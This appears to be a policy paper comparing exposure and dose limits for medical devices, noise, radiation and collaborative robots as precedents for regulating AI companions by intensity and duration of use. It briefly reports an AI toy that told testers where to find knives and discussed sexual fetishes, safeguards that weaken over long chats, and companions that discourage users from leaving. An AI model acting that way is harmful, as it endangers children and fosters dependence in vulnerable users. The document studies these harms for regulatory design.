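| Way of counting | Amount | Duration class |
|---|---|---|
| Longest unbroken session (EU device law) | 50 minutes | Transient |
| Total time | 50 hours | Prolonged |
| Contact days (ISO 10993-1) | 60 days | Long-term |

Contact days measure habitual use well but capture little of its intensity. Five minutes a day for 60 days is long-term contact, and so is ten hours a day for 60 days. Someone who used a product once a month for two years would have 24 contact days, the same as someone who used it all day for 24 days in a row. For companions, a regulator would probably need both the number of days and the hours per day. The medical device industry is still working out the details, and NSAI lists guidance on intermittent contact among six documents that ISO's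 committee is preparing.

The standard also requires a device's maker to treat contact as long-term if the device contains a chemical that is known to build up in the body and could reach the patient, unless the maker can justify doing otherwise. The risk of cumulative harm can therefore justify a stricter class even when each contact is short. This rule applies only when accumulation is known, so a lawmaker who wanted a similar rule for AI companions would need comparable evidence that their effects build up from one conversation to the next.

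### Radio devices: the 20-centimetre line

The US rules on radio-frequency radiation grade closeness by distance alone. A transmitter is "portable" if people generally use it with the antenna within 20 centimetres of the body, as they do with a phone. It is "mobile" if its design normally keeps the antenna at least that far from the user and anyone nearby, as with a wireless unit on a desk. A talking toy with a Wi-Fi antenna in its chest would be portable if children normally hugged it. eCFR's *Radiofrequency radiation exposure evaluation* covers mobile devices, and CustomsMobile's page of the same title covers portable ones.

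The line between portable and mobile devices mainly determines what the maker has to measure. For portable devices at frequencies up to 6 gigahertz, makers measure the specific absorption rate, which is the power absorbed per kilogram of body tissue. The limit for consumers is 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over any gram of tissue in most parts of the body. For mobile devices, which are used farther from the body, makers can usually measure field strength at the relevant distance. Portable devices need the more direct test because field strength very close to an antenna is a poor guide to how much power the body absorbs.

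A single transmitter with an average power of one milliwatt or less is generally exempt from routine exposure evaluation, even if its owner wears it against the skin. The exposure rule therefore includes a small capability threshold. A similar threshold for AI could exempt the makers of very simple talking toys from duties meant for companions that can sustain a relationship.

Under the radio rules, a phone maker can't claim lower exposure by arguing that people make only a few short calls a day. It may average power over time only if the pauses are built into how the device transmits, and over no more than 30 minutes. Makers of equipment for trained workers may account for actual working patterns and use looser limits, because these workers know about their exposure and can control it. A warning label or manual never qualifies a consumer device for the looser limits. If companion law followed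 this model, a pop-up reminding the user that she is talking to a machine would not move an app into a lower tier.

### Severity, intended use and actual use

| Scheme | What raises the exposure grade | Where severity comes in | What evidence of use counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1 | Contact more than once in 15 minutes, or for over 1/20 of operating time | A separate factor | Expected working patterns, with high exposure assumed if there are no data |
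| ISO 26262 | More driving time in the dangerous situation | A separate factor | Estimates of how people drive |
| EU device law | Longer continuous use | Special rules for vital organs and for software | The maker's intended purpose |
| ISO 10993-1 | More contact days | A later estimate of risk | Intended use and systematic overuse |
| US radio rules | An antenna within 20 cm of the body | The absorption limits | How the design is generally used |

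All of these schemes consider severity as well as exposure. The first two give severity a separate rating, and EU device law builds it into the rules for particular organs. The other two sort products by contact first and consider severity afterwards. Under ISO 10993-1, the maker estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be after the device is categorised. According to the consulting firm Exponent (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration does not recognise the new edition's clause on this estimate, but only because the clause conflicts with another standard that already covers severity and probability.

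A companion law that set its tiers purely by hours of use would therefore go further than any of these precedents. It would put an hour of algebra practice in the same tier as an hour of simulated romance. To follow the precedents, the law would also have to rate the hazard, meaning what the product might do to its user in that hour. Training compute is a poor measure of that hazard for companions, but a law that drops compute still needs some way to rate it.

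The schemes also depend mostly on predictions about use. Annex VIII bases classification on a device's intended purpose, and its durations are those that the maker "normally intended". This gives makers a reason to claim narrower or shorter use. NAMSA reports that under earlier editions of ISO 10993-1, some makers wrote a maximum duration into the instructions so that regulators would accept fewer tests, even where longer use was feasible.

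The 2025 edition tries to prevent this by counting foreseeable misuse, including "use for longer than the period intended by the manufacturer". Makers must account for such overuse if information, for instance from the medical literature or monitoring after sale, suggests that it is systematic. Of the five schemes, this is the closest to grading by measured use. But it gives each product one category for all users, so one patient's overuse of a device doesn't change its category.

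Safety rules for physical products understandably rely on predicted contact, since a press or a catheter doesn't record who touched it or for how long. The provider of a companion app can usually log every session, so the rule in ISO 10993-1 could work better for companions than for the devices it was written for. If a company described its app as a tool for occasional practice but its logs showed thousands of people talking to it every night, a regulator could grade it by the logs.

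The cut-offs (15 minutes, one-twentieth, 60 minutes, 30 days and 20 centimetres) are all round numbers, and the body changes little between day 30 and day 31. Critics of an exposure tier could fairly call any limit on companion hours arbitrary, but the same objection applies to rules that engineers use every day. A more serious problem is that the effect of more hours with a companion has to be established by experiment. Product regulators already have good reason to think that more contact means more risk, because an operator who reaches into a press more often has more chances to be there when its protection fails.

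No scheme has a variable for whether a person is alone with the product. The nearest equivalents are avoidance in machinery and controllability in cars, which measure whether anyone could prevent the harm once something goes wrong. Prevention is less likely when someone uses a companion in private. Privacy might therefore fit better as a separate factor, like avoidance (P) in the machinery graph, than as part of exposure. An hour with a companion in the family kitchen and an hour in a locked bedroom would then count as the same exposure, but an app designed for the bedroom would be rated one level higher.

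## How occupational health limits dose over time

Workplace health rules limit the dose each worker actually receives, whereas product safety rules mostly classify a device by the contact its maker expects. Dose combines the strength of an exposure with its duration, and employers often have to measure their workers' exposure. A dose of companion AI would also have to account for both strength and duration.

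### Averages, short-term limits and ceilings

ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines three types of limit for chemicals in workplace air. ACGIH is an American association of workplace health specialists, and its limits are guidelines rather than law.

- The eight-hour time-weighted average is the mean concentration over a normal working day. ACGIH sets it at a level that it believes nearly all workers could breathe every day for a working lifetime without harm.
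- The short-term limit is an average over 15 minutes. It applies at every point in the day, even if the eight-hour average is acceptable.
- The ceiling is a concentration that the air should never exceed, however briefly.

Suppose a solvent has an eight-hour limit of 50 parts per million (ppm). A worker spends six hours in air with 20 ppm and two hours in air with 120 ppm. Her average is

(6 × 20 + 2 × 120) / 8 = 45 ppm,

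which is within the limit. But one hour at 400 ppm followed by seven hours in clean air averages 50 ppm, so it would pass too. ACGIH gives this very pattern, one hour at eight times the limit and nothing for the rest of the shift, as a misuse of the formulas for adjusting limits to unusual schedules. At 400 ppm the solvent might irritate her lungs, or make her too drowsy to climb a ladder safely, even if her total for the day was too small to cause any long-term disease.

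Short-term limits exist to prevent such effects. Ceilings are for substances that act so fast that even a 15-minute average could hide a dangerous burst. No single limit is enough for a chemical that can do slow damage, irritate within minutes and poison at once. Most substances have an eight-hour average limit, alone or with a short-term limit, while some irritant gases have only a short-term limit or a ceiling. For substances with only an eight-hour limit, ACGIH's rule of thumb is that the concentration may exceed three times that limit for up to 15 minutes, no more than four times a day and at hourly intervals, but should never exceed five times the limit.

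Averages would hide peaks in companion use as well. Someone who talked to an app for 14 hours during one bad night, and not at all for the rest of the month, would average less than half an hour a day. Some harms would need the equivalent of a ceiling limit, because a single message encouraging suicide is dangerous however little time the user has spent on the app.

### Haber's rule

Averaging treats strength and time as interchangeable. Toxicologists call this assumption Haber's rule, after the German chemist Fritz Haber, who studied poison gases:

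concentration × time = constant.

If four hours at 100 ppm produce a certain effect, two hours at 200 ppm or one hour at 400 ppm should produce it too.

The rule works best for harm that accumulates and does not heal. It fails when the body can clear a substance or repair the damage between exposures, because a slow exposure then does less harm than a fast one of the same total. Taken literally, it also predicts that a trace of any poison will eventually have the full effect if a person breathes it for long enough. For many gases, toxicologists get a better fit by raising the concentration to a power:

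concentrationⁿ × time = constant.

If n is 2, doubling the concentration cuts the permissible time to a quarter instead of a half. Neither formula accounts for people who become more sensitive with each exposure. ACGIH notes that some workers react more strongly to a chemical after earlier exposures, as happens with people who have become allergic to the preservative methylisothiazolinone.

Applied to a companion app, Haber's rule would imply that ten six-minute conversations have the same effect as one hour-long conversation. A regulator who only added up minutes would be assuming this, perhaps unknowingly.

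### The noise calculation

Noise regulation is the clearest working example of a dose limit. Its unit of strength is the dBA, a decibel adjusted for the sensitivity of the human ear. Every increase of 3 decibels doubles the sound energy. NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998), from the US government's research institute for workplace safety, recommends a limit of 85 dBA over eight hours and halves the permitted time for every 3 decibels above that. The time in hours at level L is

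T = 8 / 2^((L − 85)/3).

A worker may stay for four hours at 88 dBA. At 100 dBA the exponent is 5, so she may stay for 8/2⁵ hours, or 15 minutes.

Most people meet several noise levels in a day. The employer therefore divides the time at each level (C) by the time permitted at that level (T) and adds the results:

dose = 100% × (C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + …).

If a carpenter runs a saw at 100 dBA for half an hour, works for four hours at 85 dBA and spends the rest of the day somewhere quiet, her dose is 100% × (0.5/0.25 + 4/8) = 250%, or two and a half times the recommended maximum.

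OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, would let her carry on. Its limit is 90 dBA over eight hours, and it halves the time for every 5 decibels instead of every 3. The formula, as AIHA's *Allowable Exposure Time* gives it, is

T = 8 / 2^((L − 90)/5).

*Occupational noise exposure*, the OSHA rule as published in the eCFR, allows a worker two hours a day at 100 dBA or 16 hours at 85 dBA. If she spends half an hour at 100 dBA and four hours at 85 dBA, her dose is 100% × (0.5/2 + 4/16) = 50%. That is within the limit, but it is also the "action level" at which her employer must begin monitoring, training and yearly hearing tests.

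The exchange rate is the increase in decibels that halves the permitted exposure time. The dispute over it is about whether quiet spells during the day let the ear recover, as the 5-decibel rate assumes. That rate grew out of 1960s criteria that assumed regular bursts of noise with enough quiet in between. NIOSH recommended it in 1972 but switched to the 3-decibel rate as evidence for the latter accumulated. Animal experiments show some recovery during quiet periods, but NIOSH points out that lulls in a factory are noisier and less evenly spaced than those in a laboratory. The 3-decibel rate applies Haber's rule to sound energy, and some researchers whom NIOSH cites would use it only within a single day, because over longer periods it would let someone take a lifetime's noise in a few hours.

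A limit on companion use would also need an exchange rate. A regulator would have to decide how much to shorten the permitted time for a more intense relationship, and whether a day away from the app undoes any of the effect.

Even a well-founded limit leaves some risk. NIOSH estimates that 40 years at 85 dBA would give about 8% of workers a hearing impairment they would not otherwise have had. At 90 dBA, OSHA's limit, the figure is 25%, and at 80 dBA it is about 1%. These estimates are rough despite decades of research. For 60-year-olds with more than ten years of exposure at 85 dBA, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3% to 16.6%. NIOSH also keeps an absolute cap of 140 dBA, and it quotes one researcher as saying this number was "little more than a guess when it was first proposed".

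### Duties that rise with dose

The European Union's *Directive 2003/10/EC* (2003) gives employers different duties at three levels of daily noise.

| Average over eight hours | Main duties |
|---|---|
| 80 dBA (lower action value) | Offer ear protection, inform and train workers, and make hearing tests available if there is a risk to health |
| 85 dBA (upper action value) | Carry out a programme to reduce the noise, mark the noisy areas, ensure that workers wear ear protection, and give them the right to a medical hearing check |
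| 87 dBA (limit value) | Never exceed it; if it happens, reduce the exposure at once, find the cause and prevent a repeat |

By the 3-decibel calculation, the carpenter's day averages about 89 dBA, which is above all three values. The limit applies to the noise that reaches her ear through any protection she wears, so good earmuffs could bring her below 87 dBA. The two action values apply to the noise around her, whether or not she wears earmuffs, so her employer can't avoid the duty to quieten the workshop by handing them out.

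An exposure tier for companion AI could follow the same pattern. Modest use might require the provider to inform the user, and heavier use might require it to change the design or offer an independent check on the user's wellbeing. Such a scheme could have an effect even if few people reached an absolute limit. By comparison, the EU AI Act uses a single threshold of 10^25 FLOP, at which most of the duties for powerful models start.

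An employer's duties on noise also depend on each worker's dose. Two carpenters who use the same saw for different lengths of time can be in different tiers, whereas medical device rules give a catheter one class for all patients. If companion law worked this way, a provider would owe more to a teenager who talks to the app every night than to someone who opens it twice a month, and the app as a whole would not need a tier.

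### Why workers may receive more radiation than the public

Radiation limits depend on who is exposed. In the EU, an adult who works with radiation may receive up to 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for workplace safety. The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that reflects the likely harm to the body. Apprentices and students aged 16 to 18 may receive up to 6 mSv, and the limit for a worker's unborn child is 1 mSv. *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) also sets a limit of 1 mSv for members of the public.

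A millisievert does as much harm to an adult worker as to an adult living next to the plant, but the worker's limit is twenty times higher because their circumstances differ. The worker has accepted the job and is paid for it, while the neighbour hasn't agreed to the exposure. Employers also train workers and monitor their doses, whereas neighbours don't wear dosimeters. In the US, where the yearly limit for workers is 5 rem (50 mSv), AIP reports that employers must provide training above 0.1 rem and measure each worker's dose above 0.5 rem. The public also includes babies, pregnant women and people who are already ill, so the public limit has to be low enough to protect them.

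Most companion users are more like members of the public than like workers. They have no training, no one monitors their health, and some are children. They choose to use the product, which supports a looser limit for adults, but a lonely 14-year-old's consent is a weaker justification. The EU's public limit also applies to the sum of a person's doses from all authorised sources. If each companion provider applied only its own limit, someone using three apps could stay within all three limits and still spend her whole evening on them, because no provider would see the total.

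The EU's dose limits do not apply to medical exposures, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive. A patient who needs a scan gets the benefit as well as the dose. Medical exposure may be the closest parallel to an AI companion that relieves someone's loneliness, although a doctor decides whether a scan is worth the radiation and no one makes that judgment about the companion.

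How strict dose limits should be is partly a political choice. In 1991, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its limit for workers so that their risk of dying from a cancer caused by the job would roughly match the risk of death in other industries, according to a rule it proposed in July 2026. The commission assumed that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. Because even a dose below the limit would then carry some risk, operators have also had to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable.

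The 2026 proposal would replace this extra duty with fixed measures at particular doses and leave the limits unchanged. An executive order had told the commission to consider a definite safe dose. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the commission concluded that the science does not currently support one for effects such as cancer. If harm from companions also has no threshold, a cap on hours would not prevent all harm, and the law would have to settle what providers owe users who stay within the cap.

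### The hierarchy of controls

Safety professionals use the hierarchy of controls to rank ways of reducing a risk. Its five levels appear below from most to least preferred, with possible equivalents for a companion app.

| Control | Workshop noise | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Buy the wood ready cut | Offer minors no romantic characters |
| Substitution | Use a quieter saw | Offer a plain tutor or assistant instead |
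| Engineering | Enclose the saw | Remove replies that discourage the user from leaving |
| Administrative | Limit each worker's time at the saw | Cap hours or require breaks |
| Personal protection | Wear earmuffs | Rely on warnings and the user's own screen-time settings |

Controls near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls depend on people's behaviour every day, while those near the top work without anyone having to remember them. People are less careful than the instructions require. NIOSH recommends subtracting 25% from the labelled noise reduction of earmuffs, 50% for mouldable earplugs and 70% for other earplugs, because workers get less protection from them than laboratory tests suggest.

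The law follows this order only in part. The EU's noise directive requires employers to tackle noise at its source and to use ear protection only if other means can't prevent the risk. OSHA's rule also puts ear protection last, but lets employers choose freely between engineering a quieter workplace and rearranging workers' hours.

In occupational health, limiting hours is one of the less favoured ways to reduce a risk, which weakens the case for equating exposure-based regulation with time limits. If the hazard is relationship-seeking behaviour, changing the model's behaviour protects every user throughout their use, whereas a time cap leaves them exposed until they reach it. But dose can still determine who has to act. Under the noise directive, a high dose triggers a duty to reduce exposure to noise, and a shorter shift is only one way to do that. A law could similarly use hours of contact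 to identify which apps must change their design, without limiting how long people use them.

The comparison is imperfect because noise is an unwanted by-product, and a quieter saw cuts wood just as well. Warmth and memory may be what users value in a companion app, so a redesign that made the app safer could also make it less useful to them.

### What a dose limit needs

A dose limit requires a way to measure both the strength and the duration of an exposure. For noise, a meter measures the strength and a clock measures the duration. A companion's provider can log time precisely, but the strength of the exposure has no accepted unit. In the noise formulas, a regulator would know C, the time spent, but not L, the strength, and so could not calculate T, the time permitted. Counting hours alone would treat every conversation as equally strong, so a true dose limit would also require some measure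 of emotional intimacy or of the model's behaviour.

Regulators also need to know the dose-response curve, the relation between the amount of an exposure and the size of its effect. NIOSH could estimate the curve for noise by comparing the hearing of workers exposed to different noise levels. Hearing loss rarely leads people to take noisy jobs, but loneliness may well lead people to spend more time with an AI companion. Surveys of users can therefore mislead, and experiments matter more than they did for noise. Trials of relationship-seeking AI suggest that the curve isn't a straight line. If light use helps and heavy use harms, a limit could be useful, but its level would be much harder to derive than if every extra hour did the same damage. Some chatbot laws already contain time limits, but no curve for chatbot use is as well established as the one for noise.

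Limiting exposure requires someone who controls the setting. An employer owns the saw, sets the rota and can send a worker home. Control over companion AI is divided. The provider can change the product for millions of people overnight, which is more control than an employer has over a saw, but it has no authority in a teenager's home and can't stop her from opening a rival's app when her time runs out. Her parents have some authority at home but can't change the model. Companion AI therefore meets this condition for duties about design, but only partly for limits on total use.

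Health surveillance identifies people whom an exposure limit has failed to protect. OSHA requires a baseline hearing test within six months of a worker's first exposure at the action level, normally after at least 14 hours away from workplace noise, and another test every year. If the worker's hearing has worsened by an average of 10 decibels at certain pitches, the employer must notify her in writing within 21 days and, unless a doctor finds that the loss is unrelated to work, improve her ear protection. EU employers who learn that noise at work has damaged one person's hearing must also arrange checks for others with similar exposure. Companion AI has no such system. Questionnaires can measure loneliness or dependence, but someone would have to test users before their first conversation to get a useful baseline, then repeat the test for years. If the provider ran the tests, it would gain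 a record of its users' mental health in addition to what they had confided to the app.

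## Physical closeness of robots and toys in the home

Engineers can measure how hard a robot presses on someone's arm, but they have no unit for the strength of a conversation with a companion app. Robot safety standards set numerical limits on physical contact. These limits come from tests on healthy adults and apply to workplaces, so they are hard to transfer to homes with children or frail people.

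### From fences to shared space

Factories have traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have also developed collaborative robots, or cobots, which are lighter, have rounded edges and can work beside people. *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications* (Zimmermann, 2024), a presentation for the German accident insurers' association DGUV, distinguishes three arrangements. In coexistence, the robot and the worker have separate workspaces. In cooperation, they sometimes work in the same space at the same time, and in collaboration, they work together permanently. These arrangements form a rough exposure scale, since each brings closer or longer contact than the one before.

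In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for shared workspaces that describes four ways to protect people. A worker can guide the robot by hand, the robot can stop when she enters its area, or it can adjust its speed to keep a safe distance from her. The fourth method, power and force limiting, lets the robot touch her if the contact stays below set limits. ISO moved these rules into its main standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2, in February 2025. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that ISO put the contact limits in an annex without changing them. Since September 2026, EU authorities have presumed that machines built to the new edition meet the legal safety requirements it covers, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

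The 2025 edition uses "collaborative" to describe only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings, and no longer the robot itself. Zanella and colleagues explain that people had come to believe collaborative robots were inherently safe and took too few precautions. The same robot arm now needs separate assessments for handing over sponges and for holding a knife.

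The revision is a good precedent for regulating a system's use instead of its capability, but it still takes capability into account. Its sister standard, ISO 10218-1, puts very weak robots that pose no significant hazard in a separate class. Their control systems usually need only performance level b on the ISO 13849-1 scale.

### How hard a robot may press

The limits differ by body region and type of contact. In a clamping contact, the robot traps a body part against something, so the person can't pull away. In a brief blow, the body part can recoil, and the contact lasts less than half a second. The table gives some of the limits from DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), which ISO/TS 15066 adopted. Ten newtons (N) is about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar.

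| Body region | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Clamping force (N) | Force of a brief blow (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 110 | 65 | No higher limit |
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | No higher limit |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 |
| Back and shoulders | 160–210 | 210 | 420 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 440 |

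A robot has to meet both the pressure limit and the force limit. The pressure limit matters most for edges and corners, and the force limit for padded surfaces, which could injure deeper tissue without hurting the skin. Because tissue tolerates short loads better, the limits double for a brief blow, except to the head. DGUV says that designers should keep robots away from people's heads, and that a robot must never touch the eyes or larynx.

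The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure became painful. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the participants began to feel pain at or below that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries.

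Later experiments suggest that the pain limits are not especially cautious. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022) found that pain began below the values in ISO/TS 15066, although participants could bear more than those values and very few had even minor bruises. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, swung a weighted pendulum at the shoulders and thighs of 37 people aged 19 to 32. All were men, because few women applied, and the researchers excluded anyone with a chronic disease. None of these figures shows what a toddler or an 85-year-old with brittle bones could tolerate.

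Engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. Let F be the force limit, k the stiffness of the body part, and m₁ and m₂ the effective masses of the robot and the body part. The maximum speed is

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂.

The formula follows from conservation of energy. At the deepest point of the impact, the tissue has absorbed energy ½μv², and a spring compressed with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives v.

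Take an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg tool. The specification counts half the moving mass plus the load, so m₁ is 12 kg. It gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. If the hand is free to recoil, μ is 0.57 kg and the limit is 280 N, so the arm may move at

280 / √(0.57 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 metres per second,

which is about walking pace. If the hand is trapped against a table, it can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite in such cases, which makes μ equal to 12 kg. With the clamping limit of 140 N, the maximum speed is

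140 / √(12 × 75,000) ≈ 0.15 metres per second.

The arm, tool and hand are the same in both cases, but the permitted speed is about a ninth as high when the person cannot move away.

The specification doesn't make clear whether a robot that traps a hand and backs off within half a second has delivered a brief blow. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out in *ISO/TS 15066* that one passage of the specification defines a brief blow by the person's freedom to recoil, while another adds short duration. An engineer who went by duration alone could use the calculation for a free hand and allow a speed of 1.35 metres per second. At that speed, the spring model predicts a force of nearly 1,300 N on the trapped hand, more than four times the limit for a brief blow. Kirschner and colleagues applied the competing readings to four commercial robots and concluded that the specification needed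 correcting. A law that graded companion AI by closeness or duration could cause similar disputes if it mixed the two in one definition.

Because a lighter body part recoils more easily, the formula would allow a robot to move faster around a child's hand than around an adult's, unless someone also lowered the force limit for children. The adult data don't show how much lower it should be.

The contact limits depend on how long a contact lasts, but only at the scale of fractions of a second. The same force limits apply to a worker who spends eight hours a day beside a robot and a visitor who spends five minutes there. The worker's longer hours make an accident more likely, but a separate risk assessment has to account for that.

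### One robot in three places

Suppose a manufacturer sells three humanoid robots with identical hardware and software, each with an arm whose effective mass is 12 kg. One customer puts the robot in a fenced factory cell, another in a warehouse aisle, and a third in a bedroom, where it helps an elderly man at night.

| | Factory cell | Warehouse aisle | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| People nearby | Nobody while it runs | Trained adults | The man, his carers and visiting grandchildren |
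| Ability to move away | Not needed, because the fence prevents contact | Good, since workers are upright and alert | Poor if he is asleep or can't get up alone |
| Time near people | A few minutes at each repair | Short encounters throughout a shift | Several hours every night |
| Speed limit for touching a hand | None while the fence is closed | 1.35 m/s if the hand is free | 0.15 m/s if the bed frame traps the hand |

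A rule based on motor power or training compute would put all three robots in one tier. The speed limits in the last row are workplace figures, applied to the bedroom only for illustration, and they may be too high for a frail man.

Strict limits would also make the robot less useful. At 0.15 metres per second, it would take almost seven seconds to move its hand one metre. The man might reasonably prefer a faster helper and accept a small risk of bruises, but his grandchildren can't make that choice.

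A fixed robot arm stays upright when someone cuts its power, but a humanoid needs power to balance and may fall without it. In a factory cell it would hit the floor, but in a bedroom it could land on someone, so pressing the emergency stop could cause an injury.

### Standards for home robots and humanoids

The contact limits in ISO 10218-2 do not officially apply in homes. According to ISO (2025), the standard excludes consumer products, personal healthcare, machines that lift people, and any place where the public or non-working adults have access. Home robots come under ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots, in particular mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. It assumes that users may be of any age or ability. By June 2026, a new edition covering service robots in homes and businesses had reached its final draft.

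Neither standard was designed around humanoids. The engineers' association IEEE (2025) reports that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable without power. ISO cited such gaps as its reason for starting ISO 25785-1, a new standard for robots that balance actively. Novanta, a company in the working group, says development began in July 2025 and should take three years, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

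The new standard won't cover homes. The committee draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. Humanoids will therefore probably get a dedicated standard for warehouses, where people are trained and can step aside, before they get one for homes.

ISO is also drafting a standard for requirements common to industrial and service robots. The working draft separates the two by who can be near the robot. Industrial robots work where the public has no access or only restricted access, while service robots may work anywhere and with people of any age or ability. This is in effect a two-tier exposure scheme, but it doesn't account for hours of contact or, judging by its stated scope, emotional effects. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather's presentation for the standards body ASTM,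 lists emotional influence and untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook.

### Products on sale and the law

Home humanoids have only recently become consumer products. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for household chores that weighs about 30 kg. The first deliveries were planned for 2026. AI toys are much cheaper and have spread faster.

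A tier based only on physical closeness would miss the problems in the best-known AI toy incident, which involved no physical force. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the company FoloToy, had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual fetishes with them. PIRG also found that toys' safeguards weakened as conversations went on. FoloToy withdrew the bear, then put it back on sale. Kumma would easily pass every force limit in the table above.

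EU law on robots will change on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, notes that the regulation addresses software, autonomous systems and AI. The regulation may not cover every home robot, however, because it exempts household appliances that already come under EU law on electrical or radio equipment.

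AI that keeps people safe around machines, such as a vision system that detects them, would have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU removed this overlap in 2026 by exempting machinery from most of those duties. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so its emergency brake never engages. Without a record of the failure, nobody could tell whether the sensors or the training data caused it. Their concern is for workers, but a family whose robot fell on a child would have the same difficulty.

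A new EU toy safety regulation, which will apply from August 2030, requires manufacturers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health. That goes further than the robot standards, which deal mainly with bodily injury. In California, state senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill in January 2026, SB 867, that proposed a four-year ban on toys with companion chatbots. Such a ban depends on a design feature and the user's age, not on hours of use.

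### Whether a body deepens attachment

If a physical body made people more attached to an AI system, physical closeness would be relevant to emotional harm as well as injury. The shutdown of Moxie is often the first case cited. The company Embodied sold Moxie, a robot about a foot tall with large green eyes and the voice of a boy of about eight, to help children learn social skills. The robot relied on the company's servers, and when Embodied abruptly closed the service, parents posted videos of children sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend.

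In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the closure to study whom the public holds responsible. They chose four videos that showed distressed children from 11 they found about the shutdown, cut them into a four-minute film, and showed it to 72 American adults. When asked who was to blame, participants mentioned the company most often, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. Some thought Moxie should have kept basic functions that worked without the internet. Participants disagreed sharply on whether such services should have to continue after a company closes, and some opponents worried about prolonging an unhealthy dependence.

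The study is good evidence that a child can grieve for a robot, but it provides little evidence of how common or lasting such grief is, because the researchers selected videos of distress and did not examine any children. It also does not show that Moxie's body was the cause. Yang and colleagues write that physical robots create deeper bonds than chatbots, but they take this from earlier research and had no comparison group of their own. They also note that adults have grieved after losing access to Replika, which has no physical body. Moxie's voice, its marketing as a friend and its daily conversations could all have produced attachment without a physical body.

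In a four-year study of 19 families with reading robots, 18 kept the robot after their children had outgrown it and continued to charge and display it at home. Some of that attachment may depend on having an object to keep, but families also keep old teddy bears, which cannot speak.

In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) asked 17 people in close relationships with AI companions what a visible body might change. For three weeks, participants photographed everyday situations in which they talked to their companion or could imagine doing so. The researchers used AI to add the companions to the photos, as they might appear through mixed-reality glasses, and then interviewed the participants. Participants expected an embodied companion to feel more present and supportive, but also more intrusive. Chen and colleagues call this "relational escalation" and argue that it could increase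 emotional dependence and lead people to disclose more.

These are predictions by people who had never lived with such a companion, all recruited from Reddit communities for AI companions. The companions they imagined also had no physical body, so the study cannot show what touch or weight would add. It gives regulators a hypothesis to test. A proper test would randomly assign families a robot or a plain speaker with the same model and voice, then compare attachment over several months. Without such evidence, lawmakers would do better to assess emotional intimacy separately than to infer it from whether the companion has a body.

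A visible body could reduce one part of exposure. Chen and colleagues found that embodiment can reveal a private relationship to other people, who may then judge it. For example, parents would notice a teenager's robot at the dinner table more easily than an app hidden on her phone.

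## What trials show about duration of use

A robot arm can injure someone in half a second. The emotional harms that people fear from AI companions would take longer to develop, but "longer" can mean several things:

- the length of one conversation, in minutes or messages;
- the total time per day, across all conversations;
- the number of weeks in which someone keeps coming back;
- the age of the relationship, which can reach years even if use is light.

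If the teenager who talks to her companion for an hour a night cut down to ten minutes, her daily total would fall by five-sixths, but her weeks of repeated use and the age of the relationship would keep increasing. A regulator therefore has to know which of the four aspects of use makes harm more likely. The best way to find out is to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, which researchers have rarely done.

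### Four weeks with a model that seeks a relationship

In the most detailed trial, Kirk and colleagues found attachment to versions of Llama-3.1-70B. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten finished.

The researchers varied how strongly the model's replies invited a relationship. They collected thousands of paired replies, one inviting a relationship and the other avoiding it, and used them to train a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity towards the inviting kind. Adding the vector makes the model warmer and more likely to simulate emotion and talk about itself, while subtracting it makes the model colder and more formal. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength. Each participant talked to one of five versions, from λ = −1 (the most relationship-avoiding) through 0 (the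 ordinary model) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking).

Steering is harder for users to undo than written instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style midway through a conversation, models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate test with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the model seemed rose linearly with λ. λ can therefore serve as a rough unit of exposure strength, which companion AI otherwise lacks, but only for this vector and model.

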